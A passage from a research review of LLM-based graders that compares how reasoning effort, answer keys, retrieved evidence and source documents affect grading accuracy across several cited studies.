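| Prompt written by an automatic optimiser | 0.546 | 0.669 | +0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |

Under the optimiser's prompt, the grader has to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which it has no room to do without reasoning. On single notes without a twin for comparison, the prompt without reasoning flagged 10.3% of the incomplete notes and 9.6% of the complete ones, so its flags were useless for telling them apart. With reasoning and a majority vote over three runs, it flagged 32.1% of the incomplete notes and 2.1% of the complete ones. The optimiser had tested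 all its candidate prompts without reasoning, so its tests could not show how good this one could be.

Without reasoning, the hand-written prompt performed much better than the plain one, but it barely improved when the grader could reason. A ceiling doesn't explain the small gain, because the plain prompt overtook the hand-written one with reasoning. However, the hand-written prompt's high-reasoning result comes from a single run, and the interval includes gains of up to 0.07.

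Longer reasoning did not help with one kind of omission, where someone deletes the main statement of a fact from a note but leaves a second mention of it. In these cases, all four prompts stayed near chance even with reasoning, between 0.495 and 0.546.

Reorganising the task worked better than lengthening the reasoning. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that extracts the facts from the transcript and then checks whether the note contains each one. It reached 0.786 with no reasoning in the checking step. The best single prompt, which had both the fact list and high reasoning, reached 0.699 and cost about three times as much per note as that checking step.

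### Varying reasoning and supplied material together

An experiment that tests whether reasoning can replace supplied knowledge needs four conditions: neither, reasoning alone, supplied knowledge alone, and both. The first two rows of the clinical table cover all four. The fact list added 0.064 without reasoning and 0.029 with it. If the list had helped as much with reasoning as without it, the grader with both would have scored about 0.73 instead of 0.699, so a grader that reasons may be coming up with some of the listed facts itself. This reading is tentative because both results with the list come from single runs, and three runs of the plain prompt without reasoning ranged from 0.508 to 0.603.

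A more basic problem with using this experiment to answer the question is that everything on the list comes from the transcript, which the grader already has. The list saves the grader work but adds no information, so the experiment compares two ways of using the same information.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* did bring in outside help, a reference answer written by the larger model Claude Sonnet 3.5. These are the accuracies for the 4-billion-parameter grader, in percent:

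| RewardBench category | Plain | With reference | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 85.7 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 90.0 | 87.7 |
| Chat | 95.1 | 95.1 | 96.1 |

Letting the grader think worked better than giving it a reference everywhere except on safety. But the main comparison didn't include a grader that had both, so we can't tell from it whether a reference still helps a grader that thinks. The reference was also a single model's unchecked answer, and a verified answer might have done better.

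Islam and Song varied the evidence and the reasoning separately. At medium reasoning, their video grader scored 54.9% with frames spread evenly over the whole collection, 59.5% with frames chosen by a search, and 63.9% with only the two segments that contained the answer. Better evidence raised the score by up to nine points, while going from low to high reasoning raised it by half a point. In 100 pairs that their four strongest graders had misjudged, they traced about 61% of the errors to searches that missed the deciding evidence and about 16% to faulty reasoning. They varied the reasoning only with the searched frames, so their results don't show whether a grader with the right segments would benefit more from extra reasoning.

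For proofs, the comparison is between two studies. Grayzel cites work by Naik and colleagues in which graders had no reference solution and the cheap models trailed the expensive ones by about 10% in accuracy. When Grayzel provided a reference solution, his best cheap graders did as well as the expensive ones. He suggests that the solution spares the grader work it would otherwise have to do. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in other ways, and Grayzel did not run the same graders without the solution. The evidence on marking schemes does not settle the matter either, because Grayzel withheld them throughout, and Ma and colleagues, whom he also cites, reached expert-level agreement by combining them with a strong reasoning model and reference solutions.

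None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of missing knowledge. The finance experiments by Krumdick and colleagues come closest, because the human key helped even graders that could reason step by step. However, those experiments did not include thinking models.

### When there is something to work out

The results so far suggest that longer reasoning helps when the grader can derive the verdict from the prompt but needs several steps to do it. For example, the grader can check the steps of a mathematical solution or look in the note for facts from the transcript.

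Reasoning adds little when the grader has very little to work out, as with a one-line key to an exam question, or when the deciding evidence is missing, as when a search returns the wrong half-hour of video. This would explain why more effort made no difference to graders that were right 96.5% of the time or to one that was right 59% of the time.

Safety is a useful test of this account because the verdict depends on a policy that isn't given in the question or answers. The same refusal may be proper under one policy and too cautious under another. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety by 3.5 points. A rubric that defined a good refusal raised it by 11.2 points, to 95.3%, without thinking.

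### Facts that a quick verdict misses

The account leaves out what the grader has stored in its weights. If the recall rates that Calderon and colleagues measured in models answering questions also held for graders, thinking would recover roughly 10 to 20 facts in every 100. A grader without an answer key could then catch errors from the same prompt that it would miss with less thinking.

*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) provides similar evidence. GPT-5.5 listed 20 scholarly references for each of 1,000 papers, and more of them could be verified when it reasoned at high effort.

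In both cases, however, the models were producing facts, whereas a grader only has to assess a fact already in front of it. The evidence on grading is less encouraging. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, thinking brought graders little or no gain on knowledge questions. Those graders had at most 8 billion parameters and have presumably stored far fewer facts than the frontier models Calderon and colleagues tested, so they had less to recall. But more reasoning effort also made little difference to accuracy when Davidson and colleagues tested frontier models on verification.

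So there is good evidence that thinking longer helps models recover stored facts when they answer questions, but this is unproven for grading. A direct test would first establish which facts in a set of single-fact questions a frontier grader has stored, then have it grade answers with and without thinking, and with and without the answer key in each case. If thinking does recover facts during grading, it should close much of the gap between grading without the key and grading with it on stored facts, and almost none of that gap on the others.

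### What an added point costs

The first step up in reasoning usually costs the least per point of accuracy gained. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on the video pairs, going from minimal to low reasoning added $0.53 to the cost of the run and 7.5 points of accuracy, or about 7 cents a point. Going from low to high added $0.71 and half a point, or $1.42 a point. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 200 proofs, going from default to high raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61 without improving agreement. GPT-OSS-120B graded 200 proofs at its highest effort for $0.32, with about the same agreement as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

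For the small Qwen3 grader in the Reasoning category, thinking added about 13 points for each extra multiple of the plain grader's computation, a reference answer added about 16, and combining three runs added less than half a point. The figure for the reference seems to count only the longer prompt and not the larger model's computation in writing the reference, so a full count would probably narrow the reference's lead over thinking or reverse it. On safety, the reference added 24 points per multiple and thinking only 7.

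Laddha and colleagues put the saving from quick verdicts at nearly 800-fold, based on the ratio between the two output limits, 8,192 and 10 tokens. The real saving is smaller, because a reasoned verdict may not use all its tokens and the grader must process the prompt for both kinds of verdict.

Even expensive reasoning costs much less than expert labour. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high setting cost about 14 cents per proof, and the optimiser's prompt with reasoning cost Fox and colleagues 4.6 cents per clinical note. Each of the finance keys took an expert roughly an hour. For a question that comes up only once, reasoning will nearly always be the cheaper choice, provided the grader already has the facts it needs.

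## Answer keys that are incomplete, outdated or disbelieved

The finance answer keys of Krumdick and colleagues were checked repeatedly. Most answer keys get less care, and even a carefully checked key can become outdated. A grader that follows its key repeats the key's omissions and outdated facts. A grader may also fail to follow a key that contradicts what it learned in training, even when the key is in its prompt.

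### Swapping the correct key for a false one

*Judging Against the Reference* tested how often graders depart from a key by replacing correct keys with false ones. It used four public question sets, including NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. Each question had its original key and a swapped one, and GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence candidate answer to match each key. For a question about how many UC schools there are in the United States, the original key is 10 and the swapped key is 126, so one candidate answer gives 10 campuses and the other gives 126.

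Two keys and two answers make four pairings. The grading prompt, which OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark, asks whether the answer agrees with the key. A grader that does as it is told passes the answer 10 under the key 10 and the answer 126 under the key 126, and fails the two mismatches. For N questions, accuracy with one kind of key is

ACC(key) = (right verdicts on original answers + right verdicts on swapped answers) / 2N

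and the gap is

gap = ACC(original key) − ACC(swapped key)

The gap is 0 for a grader that always follows the key and 100 points for one that ignores the key and grades by the facts.

A random swap replaces the correct key with another question's answer of the same type, such as a person for a person or a number for a number. A plausible swap replaces it with a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to look like an ordinary mistake. For example, the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup was Gianluigi Buffon. The random swap replaced him with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible swap replaced him with Jens Lehmann, Germany's goalkeeper. The paper kept only false keys that all thirteen of its graders rejected when asked about them directly.

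These are the shares of right verdicts on NQ-Open with random swaps, in percent:

| Key | Answer | Verdict the key requires | GPT-4o | Qwen-3-30B | Qwen-3-30B, thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Pass | 94.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Original | Swapped | Fail | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| Swapped | Original | Fail | 91.7 | 88.7 | 83.6 | 92.6 |
| Swapped | Swapped | Pass | 26.8 | 50.6 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
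| Gap in points | | | 37.3 | 28.9 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

GPT-4o's accuracy is (94.5 + 98.5)/2 = 96.5% with the original keys and (91.7 + 26.8)/2 ≈ 59.3% with the swapped ones, which gives the gap of 37.3 points. (The rows for the thinking model imply a gap of 7.9 points instead of the 7.2 in the paper's summary figures. The difference is small enough to ignore.)

When the key was false, GPT-4o marked the true answer wrong nearly every time. It also marked the false answer wrong almost three times in four, even though that answer matched the key. In effect, an answer had to agree with both the key and GPT-4o's own knowledge, which no answer could do under a false key. A developer might notice such a key because every model would seem to get the question wrong.

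GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen rarely made this mistake. They accepted the answer that matched the false key about 98% of the time. Most of their errors were on the true answer, which they sometimes also accepted even though it contradicted the key. They behaved a little as if an answer only had to match either the key or the facts.

### Which keys a grader overrules

The gap on NQ-Open is much smaller when the false key is plausible. It falls from 37.3 points to 13.0 for GPT-4o, from 28.9 to 5.8 for Qwen-3-30B, and from 2.8 to 1.2 for GPT-5. This fits the finance experiments, where graders mostly followed keys that people had edited to be wrong. Mistakes in real keys usually resemble Lehmann rather than Joyce John II, so the figures for plausible swaps are the better guide to practice.

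The gap also depends on the subject. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's gap was 48.7 points with random swaps and 22.0 with plausible ones. Models have seen textbook science many times, so a key that contradicts it conflicts with something they know well. Swapping in a famous person led to larger gaps than swapping in an obscure one. On FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change, the gap was small for fast-changing facts. This is fortunate because the key is most likely to be newer than the grader on those questions.

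A further test used the grader's own answer as the swapped key, on questions where that answer differed from the original key. The gap between the original and swapped keys nearly vanished. *Judging Against the Reference* concludes that graders can follow the instructions and depart from them only when the key conflicts with what they know. But on these questions the original key conflicted with the grader's own answer, and the grader did about as well with it. Such conflicts are common. GPT-4o's answer differed from the key on 327 of 1,000 NQ-Open questions, though some differences were only in wording, such as "secularism" for "separationism". Still, graders seem to readily accept keys they would not have produced themselves, and to overrule a key mainly when they have good reason to think it absurd. That would explain why the human-written finance keys helped so much on the questions the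 graders had missed.

Larger models did not follow false keys more reliably. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-32B had a gap of 30.4 points, against 23.7 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Small models also had trouble applying correct keys. Llama-3.1-8B marked only 63.9% of the plausible wrong answers as incorrect when the prompt contained the original, correct key.

### Reasoning and firmer instructions

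Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before its verdict helped with plausible swaps and often hurt with random ones:

| Prompt for GPT-4o | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 27.1 |
| Told to use only the key | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 18.5 |
| Examples with swapped keys | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 25.9 |
| Step by step | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 15.7 |
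| Step by step, majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 16.7 |

The figures are gaps in points, so a lower figure means closer adherence to the key. One reasoning trace shows how the harm arises. The question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped key and the candidate answer give Bing Russell. GPT-4o notes that the reference is incorrect, recalls that the answer should be Shere Khan, and fails the candidate although it matches the key. A review of 50 traces in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one under a random swap found this kind of override in all of them. The review covered only cases that went wrong, so it shows how the errors arise but not how common they are. The explanation doesn't cover PopQA, where reasoning narrowed the gap even with random swaps. PopQA consists largely of "who" questions, for which a swapped name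 still sounds fairly natural.

Training a model to think seems to work much better than prompting it to reason. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B cut the gap from 28.9 to 7.2 points on NQ-Open and from 49.3 to 13.8 on SciQ. However, the two versions were released as separate models, so they may differ in other ways too. The benefit also depends on model size. In the 4-billion-parameter pair, thinking reduced the gap on SciQ only from 44.3 to 40.0 points. The small thinking model correctly passed 92.7% of answers that matched a false key, but it failed only 24.0% of the true answers that contradicted one.

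The simplest remedy was to instruct the grader to judge only by the answer key and ignore outside knowledge. This reduced GPT-4o's gap in every column but did not eliminate it in any of them.

### Following a text too closely, or not closely enough

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, report that GPT-5.2's performance drops steeply when a text contradicts what it knows. That seems hard to reconcile with a 2.8-point gap for GPT-5. They took questions with two defensible answers, established which answer each model consistently held, then showed it a passage that supported or contradicted that answer. They varied the task the model had to perform with the passage.

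The steep fall comes from a task in which the prompt told the model to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. So the model followed a passage it should have ignored. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that a grader's own knowledge may bias its verdicts more in stronger models, but the result suggests the opposite. A grader that behaved this way would follow a false key, as GPT-5 did nearly every time, so the two papers agree on this task.

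Another of their tasks is harder to reconcile. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with supporting passages. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, yet it showed the same fault as GPT-4o did with random swaps. However, GPT-5.2 had to find an answer in a passage, write an explanation and choose among four options, whereas GPT-5 only had to compare a sentence with a short key. The amount of reasoning may also have differed. One of the implausible passages tells people with toothache to avoid painkillers and clove oil and to apply motor oil to the tooth. Some of the drop may have occurred because such texts confused the model, not because it disregarded them. Most likely, recent models follow a short key well but may not follow a page of reference text as well.

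Sun and colleagues tested grading directly only on a small scale and with an older model. GPT-4o graded 50 free-text answers against a key and agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. One disagreement was over a question from the toothache passage, on whether a person can treat a toothache at home. The candidate answer matched the key, which was yes, but it also repeated the advice about motor oil, and GPT-4o failed it as dangerous.

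### When a grader should overrule its key

Many people would agree with GPT-4o there. They would also agree with rejecting "Bing Russell" as the name of Mowgli's enemy, and with every other rejection that the swapped-key experiment counts as wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* anticipates this objection and maintains that the key still determines which answers are correct. It says the artificial keys were a deliberate choice, needed to create controlled conflicts.

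That reply holds when the key defines what counts as correct. An exam may test the law as it stood in a given year, a company sets its own refund policy, and the answer to a question about a counterfactual story is in the story. A grader that uses outside knowledge in these cases is judging answers by the wrong standard.

The case for deferring to the key is weaker when the key is only somebody's attempt to record a fact. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) uses the question of where EMNLP, a conference on language processing, takes place "this year". The answer was Suzhou in 2025 and is a city in Hungary in 2026. A grader whose training ended in 2024 should defer to a key from 2025, but a grader working in 2026 should overrule the same key. In both cases the grader can tell that the key conflicts with its own knowledge but not which of them is out of date, though a date on the key would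 often help.

Which verdicts the grader overrules also matters. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, annotators checked the facts of 400 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of answers by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three other systems to trivia and search questions. EVOUNA's labels are based on lists of acceptable answers, which the annotators did not see. They estimated that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were correct, but only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

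Real keys therefore fail mainly by leaving out correct answers. An answer that matches a real key is nearly always correct, so a grader that rejects it, as GPT-4o did under random swaps, will usually make the grade wrong. A grader's useful corrections are to accept correct answers that aren't on the list. GPT-5's rarer error in the swapped-key experiment was to pass a true answer that contradicted a false key, which is what a grader should do when its key is outdated.

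### What a gap in the list costs

One EVOUNA question asks for the largest city in Ohio. Its reference list contains Cleveland and a few misspellings of it, but Columbus has since overtaken Cleveland. Another question asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The list contains only the Melbourne suburb of Moonee Ponds, so a grader that follows the list marks "Melbourne" wrong. An audit of 52 questions from a pilot study found the reference lists acceptable for 38 and partly wrong for 11, and left 3 unresolved.

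Such gaps lower the measured accuracy of every system, and they can also mislead developers who rely on the labels to make choices. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* looks at how developers adjust a model's stated confidence. Suppose a model is 100% confident in a correct answer that is missing from the list, and an adjustment rule lowers the confidence to 72%. Developers try to minimise the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). If the label is 1, the raw confidence scores 0 and the adjusted confidence scores 0.28² ≈ 0.08. If the gap in the list turns the label into 0, the raw confidence scores 1 and the adjusted confidence scores 0.72² ≈ 0.52, so the rule seems to have improved the confidence when it made it worse.

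The paper gives this in general form. Let Δ be the Brier score of rule a minus that of rule b, let pₐ and p_b be their confidences in an answer, w the weight of that answer, s the grader's label and Y the human one. Then

Δ(grader) − Δ(human) = −2 Σ w (pₐ − p_b)(s − Y)

An error in grading an answer therefore matters in proportion to how far the two rules disagree on it. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, but wrong rejections all have the same sign and favour whichever rule is less confident.

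In the pilot study, the labels came from exact matching, which passes an answer only if it equals a listed one after minor clean-up. Exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and passed none of the 26 wrong ones. The confidence rules selected using these labels scored 0.239 better than raw confidence on the same labels, but 0.103 worse on human labels. A system that used these rules and gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found a loss of only 0.017, with an interval that includes zero, so the effect can clearly occur but its usual size is uncertain. Language-model graders given only the lists of accepted answers avoided the mistake on the pilot answers as a whole but made it on the new ones.

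### A grader that can look beyond the list

The paper proposes a grader called FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches the list and looks for other evidence only when there is no match. The search for evidence uses the question but not the candidate answer, so a persuasive wrong answer can't steer it toward pages that seem to support that answer. The separation isn't complete, because the language model that writes the search queries may include a likely answer of its own. The model writes up to three Wikipedia queries, a program collects about 4,000 characters of passages from at most six pages, and a second model call condenses them into a note of up to six sentences or reports that they don't settle the question. This produced a note with the facts for 786 of 998 questions.

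The grader then receives the question, the list, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with a fixed order. It records whether the answer commits to anything, how it relates to the list, what the note implies about it, what the grader's own knowledge implies, and whether the answer contains a false statement about the very thing the question asks. The options for each field are fixed, and a program turns them into a base score B:

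| What the form shows | B |
|---|---|
| No substantive answer | 0 |
| Several answers with no choice among them | 0.25 |
| Matches the list, or is more precise than an entry on it | 1 |
| No match, and the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the list, and the note is silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, and the note is silent | 0.6 |
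| Different from the list, the note is silent, and the grader thinks it correct / is unsure / thinks it incorrect | 0.75 / 0.5 / 0 |

A false statement about the thing asked multiplies B by 0.25. The grader also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and the final score is

s = 0.9B + 0.1h

For the Ohio question, "Columbus" differs from the list but the note supports it, so B = 1 and the final score is 1.00. A grader given only the list scored it 0. In another case, the question was which team is nicknamed the "Black Caps", the answer was "New Zealand Cricket", and the list had "New Zealand national cricket team". FactForm treated the two names as different and the note as a contradiction, so it gave a correct answer 0.02.

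The researchers fixed the form, the prompts and the success criteria before testing FactForm on 998 new EVOUNA answers. People checked 400 of these answers, including every one on which FactForm clearly disagreed with a list-only grader, and the researchers used weights to correct for that selection. Of the 400, 384 ended up as definitely correct or incorrect. All the language-model graders ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with thinking on, so FactForm's gains are in addition to any benefit thinking gives a grader with an incomplete list. There was no run without thinking to measure that benefit.

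Because the graders can give partial scores, the wrong-acceptance rate here is the average score of the incorrect answers, and the wrong-rejection rate is the average amount by which correct answers score below 1. Balanced error is the mean of the two rates. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one.

| Grader | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Balanced error | AUROC |
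|---|---|---|---|---|
| List only, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| List only, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| List plus FactForm's note, correct or incorrect | about 0.006 | 0.184 | 0.095 | 0.909 |
| FactForm without the note | about 0.059 | 0.115 | 0.087 | 0.974 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other columns.)

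Compared with the best list-only grader, FactForm cuts wrong rejections by more than half but nearly triples wrong acceptances. Which grader is better depends on the use. If half the answers are correct, FactForm does better as long as a wrong acceptance is less than about 2.5 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. A developer filtering training data might well consider it more harmful than that. But FactForm's high AUROC means that correct answers mostly score above incorrect ones, so such a developer could set a stricter cut-off and keep part of the reduction in wrong rejections.

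### How much of the gain comes from the retrieved facts

Most of the improvement does not depend on the search. The best list-only grader has a balanced error of 0.112. FactForm has an error of 0.087 without its note, and the note lowers that by another 0.010, with an interval from almost zero to 0.019. A likely reason is that the list-only graders were instructed to use only the evidence supplied, while FactForm's form has a place for the grader's own knowledge and allows credit for slightly vague or partial answers. DeepSeek could presumably have identified Columbus as the largest city in Ohio from its own knowledge, but the list-only prompt did not allow this.

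Giving the note to the correct-or-incorrect grader improved it by 0.017. Unexpectedly, the note removed most of the remaining wrong acceptances but few of the wrong rejections. When the list has Cleveland and the note has Columbus, the prompt, unlike FactForm's rules, doesn't specify which takes precedence, and the grader seems to have stayed strict.

The test conditions favour FactForm somewhat. About half of the sample came from answers that EVOUNA labels incorrect, where the lists' omissions show up. By the weighted figures, the lists missed about 22% of all correct answers in the sample. FactForm's advantage shrinks or reverses with better lists. On answers that EVOUNA labels correct, the correct-or-incorrect grader had a balanced error of 0.192, compared with 0.244 for FactForm.

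FactForm did not keep its lead in balanced error when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek. On the 285 answers that every grader scored, its balanced error was 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the list-only graders. The intervals for those differences include zero, and Terra had declined to score many of the more contested answers under the list-only prompts. FactForm still ranked answers better. The finding that a list-only grader has the same gaps as its list is therefore well supported, but FactForm's lead in balanced error has been shown with only one model.

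The note can also be wrong or loosely worded. One question asks which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale, and the list has 8. The note described gales as spanning forces 8 and 9, and FactForm gave the answer 9 a score of 0.98. People judged 81% of the answers supported only by the note to be correct, compared with 98% of those that matched the list. These figures support FactForm's order of precedence, since a match with the list is stronger evidence than a supporting note.

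### Searching with the answer in view

Badshah and colleagues drop the list and use the candidate answer to guide the search. Their system, SAGE, also starts with a query based on the question alone. A language model summarises the top three results and assesses whether they support the candidate answer, contradict it or leave it open. That assessment shapes the next query. After three rounds, the model gives its verdict based on everything collected.

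They tested the parts separately, with GPT-4o-mini grading its own answers. These are kappas against the majority of three human annotators:

| Evidence available to the grader | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, results passed on as they are | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search, with summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

AmbigQA contains questions with more than one reading, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several pages. The first round searches from the question alone, and it accounts for a large part of the improvement, including most of it on HotpotQA. Going from one round to three adds 0.17 on AmbigQA and 0.06 on HotpotQA, but the later rounds add more evidence and also use the answer to select it, so either change could explain the gain. Running two extra searches from the question alone would have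 separated these effects.

A grader that sees the candidate answer when it searches can look up the specific claim in doubt. For example, a candidate model named Erica Campbell as the singer of the theme song for the television show *Half & Half*. Graders without search accepted the answer, but SAGE rejected it after finding sources that name Melonie Daniels. The grader may also find a page that repeats a false claim and accept it, though the evidence on this risk is indirect. When Badshah and colleagues reviewed 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority, they judged 13 of the 199 follow-up queries off-topic, but they did not count queries that leaned toward the candidate answer. The largest group of errors, 32%, came from the grader misreading accurate evidence.

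The high kappas should be interpreted with caution because the annotators treated the reference answers as the main standard, although they could look things up. If SAGE found good evidence for a correct answer that the references omit, its verdict could count as a mistake. FactForm's annotators worked without the references, so only that study can show whether a search repairs an incomplete list. SAGE's results also depend on the search engine. On AmbigQA, three rounds gave 0.91 with the default engine, 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily.

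The price per answer is similar, at about $0.0043 for SAGE and $0.0034 for two runs of FactForm, each at its own model's list prices. The difference grows when many systems answer the same questions, because FactForm writes one note per question and can reuse it, so each further answer costs about $0.0021. SAGE searches again for every answer, making ten model calls that take around 26 seconds in total. Searching from the question alone is therefore cheaper for a fixed benchmark, and it treats all candidates alike. The case for letting the answer guide the search is stronger when a customer's question comes up only once, since there is no note to reuse.

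## Showing the grader the source document instead of a model answer

A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. Kumar and colleagues showed a grader this reply by itself, and in three separate runs the grader found nothing wrong with it; the reply was fluent and careful, and it declined to guess. When they attached the passages, the same grader flagged the reply and pointed to the first passage, which gives $100 to $300 per square foot and possibly as much as $400 to $500.

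The reply would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned cost. A grader that sees only the reply can't tell whether they did, however capable it is. Knowing what builders charge would not help much, because the verdict depends on what these three passages contain. Giving the grader the passages requires no expert or new search, since the assistant had already retrieved them.

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested the effect of such material on seven public datasets. They kept the grader's model, instructions and list of error types the same and changed only the material they gave it. Most of the experiments used one grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged every item three times.

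Two experiments from 2024 made a similar comparison in research on debate, where two models argue for opposite answers in front of a grader. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), graders chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories. They were right 48% of the time without the story (about chance), 76% after a debate with verified quotations, and 92.5% with the full story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to three reading tasks and four graders. Every grader did best with the article, even the weakest, Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from debate. A follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), repeats Kenton and colleagues' caution that withholding a text creates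 only one kind of disadvantage. A grader may also reason less well than the models it grades, which giving it the article doesn't fix.

### A more expensive grader or a better-informed one

A company whose grader misses errors like the one about the house may gain more from showing it the source document than from buying a better grader. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Claude Opus 4.8, whose list prices are 10 to 17 times Gemini's. The graders read 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Gemini, the cheapest, reached 0.795 with the document, about 21 points more than Opus without it.

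With the document, Gemini wrongly rejected 15% of supported claims, down from 43%. Together with the balanced accuracies, this implies that it also caught more of the unsupported claims, about 74% instead of 58%. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels or ambiguous examples in the dataset. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined suspicious verdicts in benchmarks of this kind, including one of the eleven datasets, and attributed 117 to wrong labels, 159 to ambiguous examples and only 68 to the model.

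The second comparison used RAGTruth, the corpus that contains the house question. Its annotators marked the exact stretches of text that are wrong. The F1 score here combines recall, the share of the marked text that a grader flags, with precision, the share of the grader's flagged text that is marked.

| Grader | LLM-AggreFact, claim only (balanced accuracy) | RAGTruth, answer only (F1) | RAGTruth, with passages (F1) |
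|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.575 | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.565 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.587 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The more expensive graders were barely better than Gemini when given only the answer, but clearly better when also given the passages. So a company gets more from paying for a strong grader if it also supplies the source. Graders without the passages also flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no error, compared with 25–57% for graders with them. By a different count, Opus without the passages found 79% of the marked errors, against 61% for the other two, but a grader that flags most of the text will catch many errors by chance.

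Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that testing three graders can't establish a limit on what an uninformed grader could do. They also tried a program that looks for contradictions within the answer. With it, the uninformed grader made fewer complaints, but the share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%, because an answer can be internally consistent and still contradict its source.

The source helps most when the evidence of an error lies outside the text being graded. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues coded 49 categories of error by where that evidence lies. Showing the grader the source raised the share of errors found by 0.21 on average when the evidence was entirely outside the text, and lowered it by 0.10 when the evidence was entirely within it. The losses came from translations out of English, where attaching the English original lowered the share found by 7 to 11 points. Kumar and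 colleagues suggest that the original drew the grader's attention away from the translation's wording and towards its meaning.

Omissions are hard to detect even with the source attached, since the grader has no false sentence to check against it. In the clinical-note experiments of Fox and colleagues, eight grader designs had the full transcript. They scored notes with added or altered content below the clean version 79–94% of the time, but did so for notes with an omission only 50–63% of the time.

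### One acceptable summary among many

Many developers have a reference answer at hand and would find it convenient to show the grader that instead of a long source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on FRANK, a set of news summaries in which people labelled each sentence as faulty or correct. Every article also comes with a human-written reference summary. Gemini graded 632 sentences from 310 summaries, with these results:

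| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences caught | Correct sentences rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

(The approximate figure follows from the other two in its row.)

The article helped only by making the grader reject fewer correct sentences; the grader didn't find more faults. Giving the grader the reference summary alone was no better than giving it neither text, and adding the summary to the article removed about three-quarters of the article's gain in balanced accuracy.

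Suppose an article reports that a council voted 7 to 2 for a new bridge, which will cost £4 million. The reference summary says that the council approved a £4 million bridge. One candidate summary says that the vote was 7 to 2, and another says that it was 5 to 4. Since the reference doesn't mention the vote, the grader can't use it to tell which figure is correct. A grader that rejects whatever the reference doesn't support will reject both. With real summaries, most of the sentences it rejects for this reason are correct, because two people rarely pick the same details from a long article.

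To explain why the reference does harm even when the grader also has the article, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader compares the two short texts because this is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long one. They did not test this directly, but the rejection rates fit it, since the grader with both texts behaved much more like the grader with only the reference than like the one with only the article. Telling the grader that the reference is one acceptable summary among many might have reduced the harm, since Shi and colleagues found that references helped their graders mainly when the prompt explained how to use them.

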